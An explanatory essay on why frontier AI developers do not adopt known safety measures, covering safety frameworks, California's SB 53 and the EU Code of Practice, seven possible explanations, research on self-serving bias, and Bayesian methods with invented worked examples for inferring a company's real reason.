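# Inferring why AI developers do not adopt known safety measures

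## Safety measures left unused and the possible explanations

AI developers have a growing number of ways to reduce the risks from their systems. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders run their own tests, publish the results, or mark a model's output so that people can recognise it later. The term safety measure covers any such practice that a developer could in principle apply. Non-adoption means not applying a measure, applying it late or only on paper, or dropping it.

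*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by AI safety experts, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. Developers often give reasons for leaving a measure out, but outsiders have to judge from incomplete evidence whether those reasons determined the decision.

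### Developers, safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Lawmakers define the frontier more precisely, by the amount of computation used to train a model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies, gives California's threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and the European Union's as 10²⁵.

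A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Mainly, the developer promises to take certain precautions before it releases a model with such a capability or trains it further. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defines a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

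METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and rewrote it in February 2026. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only eight set out conditions under which they would halt development.

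A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and it shows how the company applied its framework. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives an example. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI described tests of whether the model could speed up AI research, including a set of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 fell short of the High level for self-improvement, so the safeguards tied to that level did not apply.

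### Where practice differs

The index also includes letter grades from a panel of reviewers, but the evidence behind the grades is more useful for determining which developers use which safety measures. The table below draws on the evidence Future of Life Institute staff had collected by 3 June 2026.

| Measure | Developers that use it | Developers with no public sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
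| Testing by outsiders before release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
| Published whistleblower policy (how staff can report dangers, and what protects them) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
| Bug bounty (payment to outsiders who find flaws) that covers the AI model itself | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
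| Watermark or label on AI-written text | Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral |

Some of these entries need qualifying. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to several outside bodies, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, but those tests finished only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely. xAI runs a bug bounty, but it covers ordinary security holes in its software and excludes the behaviour of its models. Anthropic, by contrast, pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests.

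The last row does not fit a simple ranking of companies from careful to careless. Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, biases the model's choice of words towards a pattern that a detector can recognise. The three Chinese developers publish no safety framework, but they label their text because a 2025 national standard requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI do not watermark text, although they appear in the middle column in every other row.

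A single company's practice can also change between models. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. None of the nine developers reported one for the flagship model that the index covered.

A gap in the middle column can mean that a company does nothing or that it discloses nothing, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which from its evidence. Five of the nine developers answered its questionnaire; xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Z.ai confirmed in its answers that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so its entry is better supported than the other four in that row. The scarcity of voluntary commitments from Chinese companies may also partly reflect what their regulators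 expect.

Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute publishing the grades has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades, but much less reason to doubt findings about whether a policy exists on a company's website.

### What the law requires

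The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observed that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Two sets of rules matter most for the developers discussed here. Several companies issued fuller frameworks as the rules' deadlines approached.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As Kodama and Chen explain, these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three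 months. With each new frontier model they must publish a transparency report, the legal counterpart of a system card. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

SB 53 leaves the choice of safety practices largely to the companies. For example, a company's transparency report must state to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require the company to hire any. California also sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later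 policy.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the practices in more detail and describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is optional, but the duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies. The EU has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and the Act scheduled enforcement by the European Commission to start in August 2026.

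Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and protect their models against theft by insiders and non-state outside attackers. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an existing one or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

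### Seven explanations

When a developer could apply a safety measure but has not, at least seven explanations are possible. The examples below illustrate each one, but none proves that the explanation was the true one in that case.

1. Fear of losing ground to competitors. The company would apply the measure if its rivals did the same. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

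2. Direct cost in money, computing power or delay. This burden would exist even if the company had no rivals. The EU Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model, for instance, while the longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported was three weeks or less, and a shorter test can bring a release forward.

3. Doubt that the measure works. OpenAI developed a watermark for text but has not deployed it, citing worries that people could defeat it by tampering and that it could stigmatise non-native speakers of English.

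4. Belief that the risk is low. A company that sees no serious danger has little reason to guard against it, and the index's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

5. Lack of staff or skill. The company is willing but cannot do the work, or cannot find anyone who can: an analysis for the California State Assembly of an earlier draft of SB 53 explained that compulsory audits would wait until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow.

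6. Objection in principle. The company would refuse even if the measure were free and effective. Mistral, which lets customers download and modify its models, told Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk.

7. Oversight or disorganisation. Nobody decided against the measure, so there is no motive to find. DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone without a password, and the database was secure again about half an hour after researchers at the security company Wiz got in touch.

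Several of these explanations are easy to confuse. Competition and direct cost tend to appear together, because a month of testing is more expensive when a rival is about to release a model. If every rival had to accept the same delay, a company that had skipped the testing only for fear of competitors would do it, while one that objected to the expense itself would still hesitate. Doubting that a measure works is also different from thinking the risk is low, since a company can take a danger very seriously and still think a particular safeguard useless against it.

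Mistral is an example of both the fourth and sixth explanations. Its leaders may see little danger in frontier models and also object to central control over them, and either view might be enough to keep the company from publishing a framework. The explanation can also vary between measures at one company. OpenAI's worries about watermarks don't explain why it let outside tests of GPT-5.5 continue after broad internal use began.

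The reason a developer leaves a safety measure unused matters because a subsidy or a supply of trained evaluators can help a developer that lacks the skill to apply the measure, but does little if the developer has the skill and is unwilling to use it.

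## What counts as a company's real reason

For anyone choosing a remedy, a company's real reason for not adopting a safety measure is the decisive cause, meaning one whose removal alone would have led the company to adopt it. People also use "reason" for other things, and two observers can disagree about an AI company's reasons simply because one means causes and the other means justifications.

### Justification, motive and cause

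The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes two kinds of reason. A normative reason favours or justifies an action to a well-informed and impartial observer. A motivating reason is something a person takes to favour an action and is guided by when she acts. The encyclopedia's earlier entry of the same title (2009) separates justification from explanation with the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and an acquaintance has persuaded him that this will destroy them. His hatred and false belief explain his action but don't justify it.

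Galahad knows why he is holding the pins, but people can act from causes they never had in mind. The motive for an action can therefore also differ from its cause.

OpenAI gave tampering as one of its reasons for not deploying a text watermark, and that reason raises all three questions. The question about justification is whether tampering defeats the watermark, which an engineer can answer without knowing how OpenAI made its decision. The question about motive is whether the people who decided were thinking about tampering. The question about cause is whether OpenAI would have deployed the watermark if tampering had been impossible. Tampering could be a sound objection that the executives discussed at length, and OpenAI might still have held the watermark back even if somebody had solved the problem.

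A critic who shows that a company's stated reason is weak has shown that the decision was poorly justified, but not that the company hid its motive, because people often act on bad arguments that they believe. Similarly, even a good argument for a decision may not have influenced the people who made the decision.

### Whether a company can have a reason

Executives at the same company often disagree, which makes it unclear whose reason counts as the company's. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List distinguishes three things people might mean when they say a group believes something. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think, such as the majority view. A common attitude is one that every member holds and believes the others hold. A corporate attitude is held by the group itself, as an agent with beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them. List argues that commercial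 corporations can have corporate attitudes.

A group's aggregate attitudes can be inconsistent even when each member's attitudes are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. List illustrates it with three people and two propositions. Here is the same pattern with three executives voting on a safety measure.

| | Is the risk serious? | Would the measure work? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
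| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company rejects the measure by two votes to one, although most of its executives think the risk is serious and most think the measure would work. A journalist who interviewed the second executive would report that the company doubted the measure, and one who interviewed the third would report that it doubted the danger, but neither report would describe what the majority believed. If the executives had instead voted separately on whether the risk was serious and whether the measure would work, and based the decision on those results, they would have adopted the measure. The voting procedure is therefore also a decisive cause of the rejection.

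Philosophers disagree about whether working through such a dilemma gives a company a mind. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argued that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and must impose consistency at the group level, which makes the group a subject with intentions. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises the book he wrote with Pettit as arguing that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and intentions to groups, though group agency still rests on individuals. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, opposes this realist view and treats group agency as a fiction.

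An outsider can look for the cause of a decision without settling this dispute. She needs to know who decided, by what procedure, and what would have changed enough of their minds to change the outcome. The beliefs that matter most are those of the person who can overrule everyone else or, if a committee decides, those of the members whose votes could have gone the other way. In the example above, those members are the second and third executives.

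Members can also be wrong about one another. List cites a survey in which most white American adults in 1968 greatly overestimated how far other white people supported racial segregation. Similarly, every member of a release team might privately want another month of testing but keep quiet because the others seem content without it. If the company then skipped the testing, the decisive cause would be a false belief about colleagues, which one open objection might be enough to correct.

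### A small model of the decision

The idea of a decisive cause is easier to apply with numbers. Suppose that a firm compares three quantities. B is the harm that it expects the measure to avoid, weighted by how much the firm cares about that harm. The direct cost in money, computing power and staff time is c. The competitive loss, L, is what the firm gives up because its rivals do not apply the measure. The firm adopts the measure if

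B > c + L.

Removing L means requiring rivals to do the same, and removing c means having someone else pay. The table shows three firms with the same B.

| | B | c | L | Total cost | Cost without L | Cost without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 (adopts) | 5 (declines) |
| Firm 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 (declines) | 5 (declines) |
| Firm 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 (adopts) | 3.5 (adopts) |

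Competition, rather than direct cost, is the decisive reason at Firm 1. The firm could truthfully complain about the direct cost, but a subsidy covering all of it would leave a competitive loss of 5 against a benefit of 4, so the firm would still decline the measure.

Firm 2's non-adoption is overdetermined, meaning that two causes are each sufficient for it, so removing only one changes nothing. A subsidy fails here, and so does a law that binds every rival. The law's failure doesn't show that competition never mattered to this firm, since competition alone would have stopped the measure even if it had been free.

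Firm 3 is the opposite case, because removing either cause would lead it to adopt. It is only half a unit away from adopting, so cutting either cost by slightly more than that will change its decision. The question of which cause is dominant therefore has no answer, even though the competitive loss is three and a half times the direct cost. A policymaker can still ask which cost is easier to reduce.

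B depends on how likely the firm thinks the harm is, how large the harm would be, and how much of it the measure would prevent. Believing that the risk is low or doubting that the measure works therefore makes B small, and either can be a decisive cause. If Firm 1 came to see that the measure would avoid a harm of 9, it would adopt the measure even if both costs stayed the same.

Two of the seven explanations listed earlier do not depend on the comparison. A firm that objects to a measure in principle declines it regardless of the numbers, and a firm that overlooks a measure never makes the comparison.

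A shortage of skilled people differs from a cost because a firm without them cannot apply the measure however much it wants to. Suppose Firm 1 also has nobody who can run the tests. If its rivals had to apply the measure too, the firm would be willing to apply it but would still need testers. Providing testers alone would not be enough either, because the firm would still be unwilling. Staffing is the decisive cause only if the benefit already exceeds the costs, as it would with B at 4 and c and L at 1 each.

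Over time, a staff shortage tends to become one of the two costs. If a firm could hire testers by offering a high enough salary, its c is large, and if it already employs suitable engineers but keeps them all on its next product, its L is large. So when a developer says it lacked the people, it matters how long the shortage lasted and what its existing engineers were working on.

### Lies, selective truths and honest mistakes

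A stated reason can differ from the decisive cause in several ways, which call for different responses. A company's spokesperson lies if she gives an explanation she believes to be false. She tells a selective truth if her explanation is accurate but omits something that mattered as much or more. If Firm 1 mentions only its direct cost of 3, it tells a selective truth that hides the decisive cause. If Firm 3 said the same, it would name one decisive cause and omit another.

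A motivated belief is a sincere belief partly shaped by the holder's interests. Someone who states one is not lying, so looking for lies will not reveal a company's motivated beliefs. A simpler possibility is that people are wrong about the causes of their own choices without having any interest in being wrong.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence for this. In one study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, so position affected the choice, but nobody mentioned it when asked for a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone said it had not.

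In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, among them "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

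Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they do not observe the process that produced it. They rely on a general idea of what would plausibly cause such a choice, so their explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. Critics later faulted the statistics in several of the studies, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that participants did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

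Unlike a choice of stockings, a decision about a safety measure usually involves meetings, memos and weeks of argument. Competition is also a noticeable and plausible cause, so executives who were moved by it should often be able to report it. But because the theory that companies skip precautions to keep up with competitors is so plausible and well known in the industry, executives may also mistakenly use it to explain a decision that resulted from a lack of time or a default nobody questioned. Statements that competition influenced a decision therefore need as much checking as statements that it didn't.

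### Experiments on self-serving judgment

The best-known experiments on how interests shape sincere beliefs come from research on lawsuits. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first, which George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1993. The researchers gave 160 students the same file on a real road accident in Texas, after which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair.

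All the students read the same pages, but those in the plaintiff's role guessed an award $14,527 higher, on average, than those in the defendant's role. Their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. These differences are large compared with the judge's figure of $30,560. Pairs who disagreed more about the award and about fairness took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) then tested a remedy on 98 business students, half of whom first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Each pair had thirty minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. The results counted towards the students' course grades. Among pairs who had listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle and the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $4,676, compared with 35% and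 $21,783 among the others. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information. They reported a similar pattern in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

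Later research supports the basic finding more firmly than the remedy or the size of the effect. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated a 1995 version in which some participants learned their role before reading the file and others only afterwards. Knowing the role first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nonetheless judged the replication successful. They traced the effect entirely to how participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour.

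Stark and Milyavsky reran the accident case with 468 law students playing lawyers. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but the bias in judgments of fairness persisted. They also cite a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which a similar exercise did not help at all.

The bias may not need a motive. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of those who drew the petitioner's side predicted that the petitioner would win, against fewer than 20% of those on the other side. The difference appeared after forty minutes with the case, and a reminder to answer as a neutral observer did not reduce it. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because earlier studies had found that the bias persists after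 the role ends, when there is no longer any motive to distort. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment in which people who investigated a case for one side became biased even though they were told to be fair and objective.

The estimate of risk made by a researcher at an AI developer might therefore shift because her job is to get a model released, even if she owns no shares in the company. Her role is also a stronger influence than that of a student who plays a lawyer for forty minutes, since she may hold it for years. But the experiments assigned people to opposing sides of a lawsuit, and none of the participants had to estimate a technical risk.

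They also assigned the roles at random, which no AI company does. People who already think the dangers are small may be more willing to work on frontier models, and people who worry about them may choose a safety team or stay away. A company can therefore end up with a low estimate of risk through hiring, without anyone changing their mind. Critics of the companies choose their jobs too. When a developer and a campaign group give different estimates of the same risk, at least one is wrong, but an outsider cannot tell which from the difference alone.

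### How competition can lower a firm's estimate of the risk

The model treated B and L as independent. If people's roles influence their judgment, a large competitive loss can also reduce the benefit that a firm sees in a measure. In the Firm 1 example, B was 4, c was 3 and L was 5. Suppose the staff who estimate B know what a delay would do to the company, and over time their estimate drifts from 4 down to 2.5. They will now sincerely say that the measure isn't worth even its direct cost, and they may never mention competition. But without the competitive loss, the estimate would have stayed at 4 and the firm would have adopted the measure, so competition is still the decisive cause.

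Removing the competitive loss at that point may not be enough. If the lower estimate persists, as the research on roles suggests it can, the firm will compare 2.5 with 3 and decline again. An observer who saw the firm decline even under a law that bound every rival might wrongly rule out competition as the reason. To explain why the firm declined, we need to know what it would have done if competition had never affected it, whereas a legislator judging whether a new law will work needs to know what the firm would do if the pressure stopped today.

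Anthropic's former safety framework gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that such a declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky (2026), the policy's lead author, acknowledged this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An incentive to reach a conclusion does not prove that anyone reached it for that reason, so an outsider needs evidence that would look different if the company's estimate of the danger were honest.

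Uneven standards of proof are one such sign. A developer can have good grounds to demand more evidence for one kind of claim than for another, because some errors do more harm than others, so it is best to compare how its staff treat two findings about the same risk. If they repeat an alarming test three times and look for flaws in its design, but immediately accept a reassuring result from a similar test, they are weighing the evidence as the students weighed legal arguments. A company that scrutinizes both results equally and still concludes that the risk is low is more credible.

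When competitive pressure has changed, the timing of changes in a company's risk estimate can help identify its real reason. An honest estimate should change when new evidence about the risk arrives. If the estimate falls shortly after a rival announces a release, without new evidence, competition is the likelier cause. It also counts in a developer's favour if it set the criteria for a dangerous result before it knew which model would meet them or what it would have to give up if one did. Timing is of little use for judging a company that has faced competition since it was founded, because there is no earlier period to compare.

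A third check is whether the firm pays to resolve its doubt. Suppose Firm 1 thinks the measure has a one-in-three chance of avoiding a harm of 12 and would otherwise avoid nothing. The expected benefit B is then 4, which is below the total cost of 8, so the firm declines. Now suppose a study could settle the question. The firm would have a one-in-three chance of learning that the benefit is 12, in which case it would adopt the measure and gain 4 after costs. If the firm's stated doubt is sincere, the study is therefore worth up to a third of 4, or about 1.3. A firm that refuses a study costing 0.2 either is much surer than it admits or would prefer not to know.

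That inference applies only to a firm that claims to be uncertain. A firm that is confident the risk is negligible has no reason to pay for the study, so outsiders need to examine its confidence with the other two checks. How much any of these signs should change an outsider's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is under one explanation than under another. For example, a company might refuse to run a test because it fears the result or because it has no qualified staff to spare. These explanations are easier to tell apart when a competent outsider offers to run the test for free, since a company that is only short of staff has good reason to accept.

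## Testing rival explanations against evidence

A likelihood ratio tells an observer how far to move her opinion, but where she ends up also depends on where she started. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on an explanation mean that it is three times as probable as its rival, so if there are only two explanations, its probability is 75%. In this form the rule is:

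posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those the observer held before she saw the evidence, and the posterior odds are those she should hold afterwards. Suppose a company refuses a free safety test from a competent outsider, and that 40% of unwilling companies would refuse such an offer, but only 10% of companies that merely lacked staff would. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an observer who thought the two explanations equally probable should now favour unwillingness by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. She would reach the same answer if the figures were 4% and 1%, so evidence that is unlikely under both explanations can still be informative if it is much less likely under one of them.

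The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so an observer has to know what the competitors are. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, warn against comparing an explanation with the bare claim that it is false. (Process tracing is the close study of evidence from a single case to find what caused the outcome.) In their example, detectives find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

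Suppose a developer books outside tests, then cancels them in the week a rival announces a new model. A company that objected to outside testing in principle would be very unlikely to book the tests, so these events are strong evidence for fear of competitors over that explanation. They are much weaker evidence for fear of competitors over a shortage of staff, because an overworked company might well cancel too.

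The same contrast appears in a real case that Fairfield and Charman analyse. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly challenged the opposition to act on its professed concern about inequality. Members of the governing coalition had told Fairfield that the right blocked the same change every time it came up in earlier reforms. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times as probable under her explanation as under the theory that Chile's party system encouraged consensus, since the party system was the same during those earlier reforms. They judged it only twice as probable under her explanation as under the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

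### Four kinds of test

Political scientists often sort evidence into four tests, which Stephen Van Evera named and Andrew Bennett developed. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines each test by whether passing it is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Likelihoods make these definitions more exact. Suppose a company skipped a month of testing, and the possible explanations are fear of competitors and direct cost. The probabilities below are invented.

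| Test | Finding | Probability if competition | Probability if direct cost | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chief executive complained about rivals that month | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The executives knew that a rival was about to release a model | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | A manager ordered staff in writing to skip the tests and launch before the rival | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
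| Doubly decisive | The company adds the month of testing once every rival agrees to do the same | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 |

Executives' complaints about rivals are straw-in-the-wind evidence. They barely change the odds that competition led a company to skip a safety test, because executives complain about rivals whatever their reasons for skipping it. A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. Here, the test is whether the executives knew about the rival's model, since they would not have hurried to beat a launch they had not heard of. If they did not know, the odds on competition fall to a tenth of what they were. If they did know, the odds less than double, because executives who worried only about the test's cost would often have known too.

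In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence changes the odds far more than failing to find it. Managers seldom write such orders down, so not finding one means little. But a manager who cared only about direct cost would almost never write one, so finding one is strong evidence against that explanation. A doubly decisive test changes the odds a lot whatever the result. The example in the table assumes that competition has not already lowered the company's own estimate of the risk.

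Bennett considers single tests of this last kind rare in social science, but an investigator can get the same effect by combining weaker ones. If six independent straw-in-the-wind tests each favor the same explanation by 1.5 to 1, together they favor it by about 11 to 1.

The label a finding deserves depends on what the investigator assumes. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect is a timid man. A reader who believes that a timid man could never strike a savage blow will treat his timidity as a failed hoop test and clear him, while a reader who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind and keep him on the list. Fairfield and Charman would drop the labels because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They point out that the figures Bennett once used to illustrate a smoking gun, 20% and 5%, give a ratio of only 4, whereas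 they would reserve "decisive" for something like 1,000 to 1.

### Looking for evidence that discriminates

Much of what an outsider can learn about an AI company fits every rival explanation. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with foreign governments, and Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a method he developed for the CIA to address it, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The method depends on diagnosticity, Heuer's term for how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. Fever, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause it.

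The analyst draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, judging how well each item fits every explanation. In the worked example, the question is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every answer, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents help distinguish between the answers, because they would be more likely if Iraq planned to retaliate. Similarly, a developer's announcement that safety is its highest priority does almost nothing to explain why it skipped a test. Companies that skipped the test because of rivals, cost or lack of staff would all be willing to make the same announcement.

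Once the grid is full, the analyst reads down the columns and looks for evidence against each explanation. The analyst provisionally favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it, because it is easy to find many facts that fit a reasonable theory. The grid should also include expected evidence that is missing. If a company ran out of staff, for example, it would probably have advertised jobs or delayed its other documents. An explanation that merely lacks support stays on the list, especially if it involves deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence.

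Counting the points against each explanation gives only a rough ranking, because one strong contradiction can outweigh several weak ones. Likelihood ratios account better for these differences in strength. Experiments have not shown that the grid reliably reduces bias, but asking what else would produce the same evidence is worthwhile even without a grid.

When evidence comes from documents or interviews, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating it as the fact that a particular source made a statement, not as the fact stated. Suppose a press officer says that the safety team had no time to write a report. If that is true, there might be an 80% chance that she would say so. If the company was unwilling, there might still be a 60% chance, because lack of time sounds better than unwillingness. Her statement then favours lack of time over unwillingness by only 4 to 3. The same statement from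 a former engineer with nothing to gain might favour it by 5 to 1.

Giving each source a fixed score for reliability is therefore a mistake. The press officer has no motive to distort the facts if the company was short of staff, but a strong one if it was not, so her reliability depends on what the investigator is trying to find out.

### An invented case

A developer might release a model without a safety report and say that its safety team was too stretched to write one. Lack of staff here means that the company would have published the report if it had had enough people, while unwillingness means that it would have left the report out anyway.

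| Finding | Probability if unwilling | Probability if short of staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company published a long report on the model's commercial uses in the same week | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Managers did not act on the safety team's requests to hire | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A laboratory offered to run the tests and write the report for free, and the company did not take up the offer | 40% | 10% | 4 |

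Together the findings favour unwillingness over lack of staff by 3 × 2 × 4, or 24 to 1. An observer who began with even odds should now put the probability of unwillingness at 96%. One who began at 1 to 4, or 20%, because she knows how small safety teams can be, should now put it at 6 to 1, or 86%. The evidence narrows the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 10, and only someone whose prior odds were below 1 to 24 would still think lack of staff more probable.

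The observer can multiply the ratios only if, under each explanation, learning one finding does not make another more or less probable. Suppose the same former employee told a newspaper about the laboratory's offer and a magazine about the hiring requests. Someone who passes on one embarrassing story will probably pass on the other, whichever explanation is true. Once the observer has counted the newspaper's story at 4, the magazine's may add nothing. In that case the total drops to 12 to 1, which gives 92% starting from even odds and 75% starting from odds of 1 to 4. The total is the same if she counts the magazine's story first, at 2, because the newspaper's story then adds only a further factor of 2.

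If the former employee made both stories up, only the report on commercial uses remains. The first observer is then at 75% and the second at 43%, so the second again thinks lack of staff is the more likely explanation. Fairfield and Charman guarded against double counting in the Chilean case. A finance ministry official and the former president had both credited the president's challenge, but the two had presumably discussed the matter, so Fairfield and Charman treated their interviews as a single piece of evidence worth 10 to 1.

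The 96% figure also depends on there being no third explanation, but the company might have been disorganised, with nobody responsible for the safety report. Its marketing department would still have published the commercial report, its managers might have left the hiring requests unanswered, and the laboratory's email might have gone unread. If each finding is as probable under disorganisation as under unwillingness, an observer who began by thinking the three explanations equally probable would end with 49% on unwillingness, 49% on disorganisation and 2% on lack of staff. Even if she had begun by thinking disorganisation half as probable as each of the others, she would end with only 65% on unwillingness.

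Unwillingness is still 24 times as probable as lack of staff, so the company's own account looks as weak as before. The observer wrongly assumed that any probability lost by lack of staff must go to unwillingness. When she discovers a new explanation, she has to assign prior odds again and recalculate. The *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* procedure is meant to prevent this mistake by having a group of people with different backgrounds list the possibilities before anyone judges them, since individuals are poor at thinking of them all.

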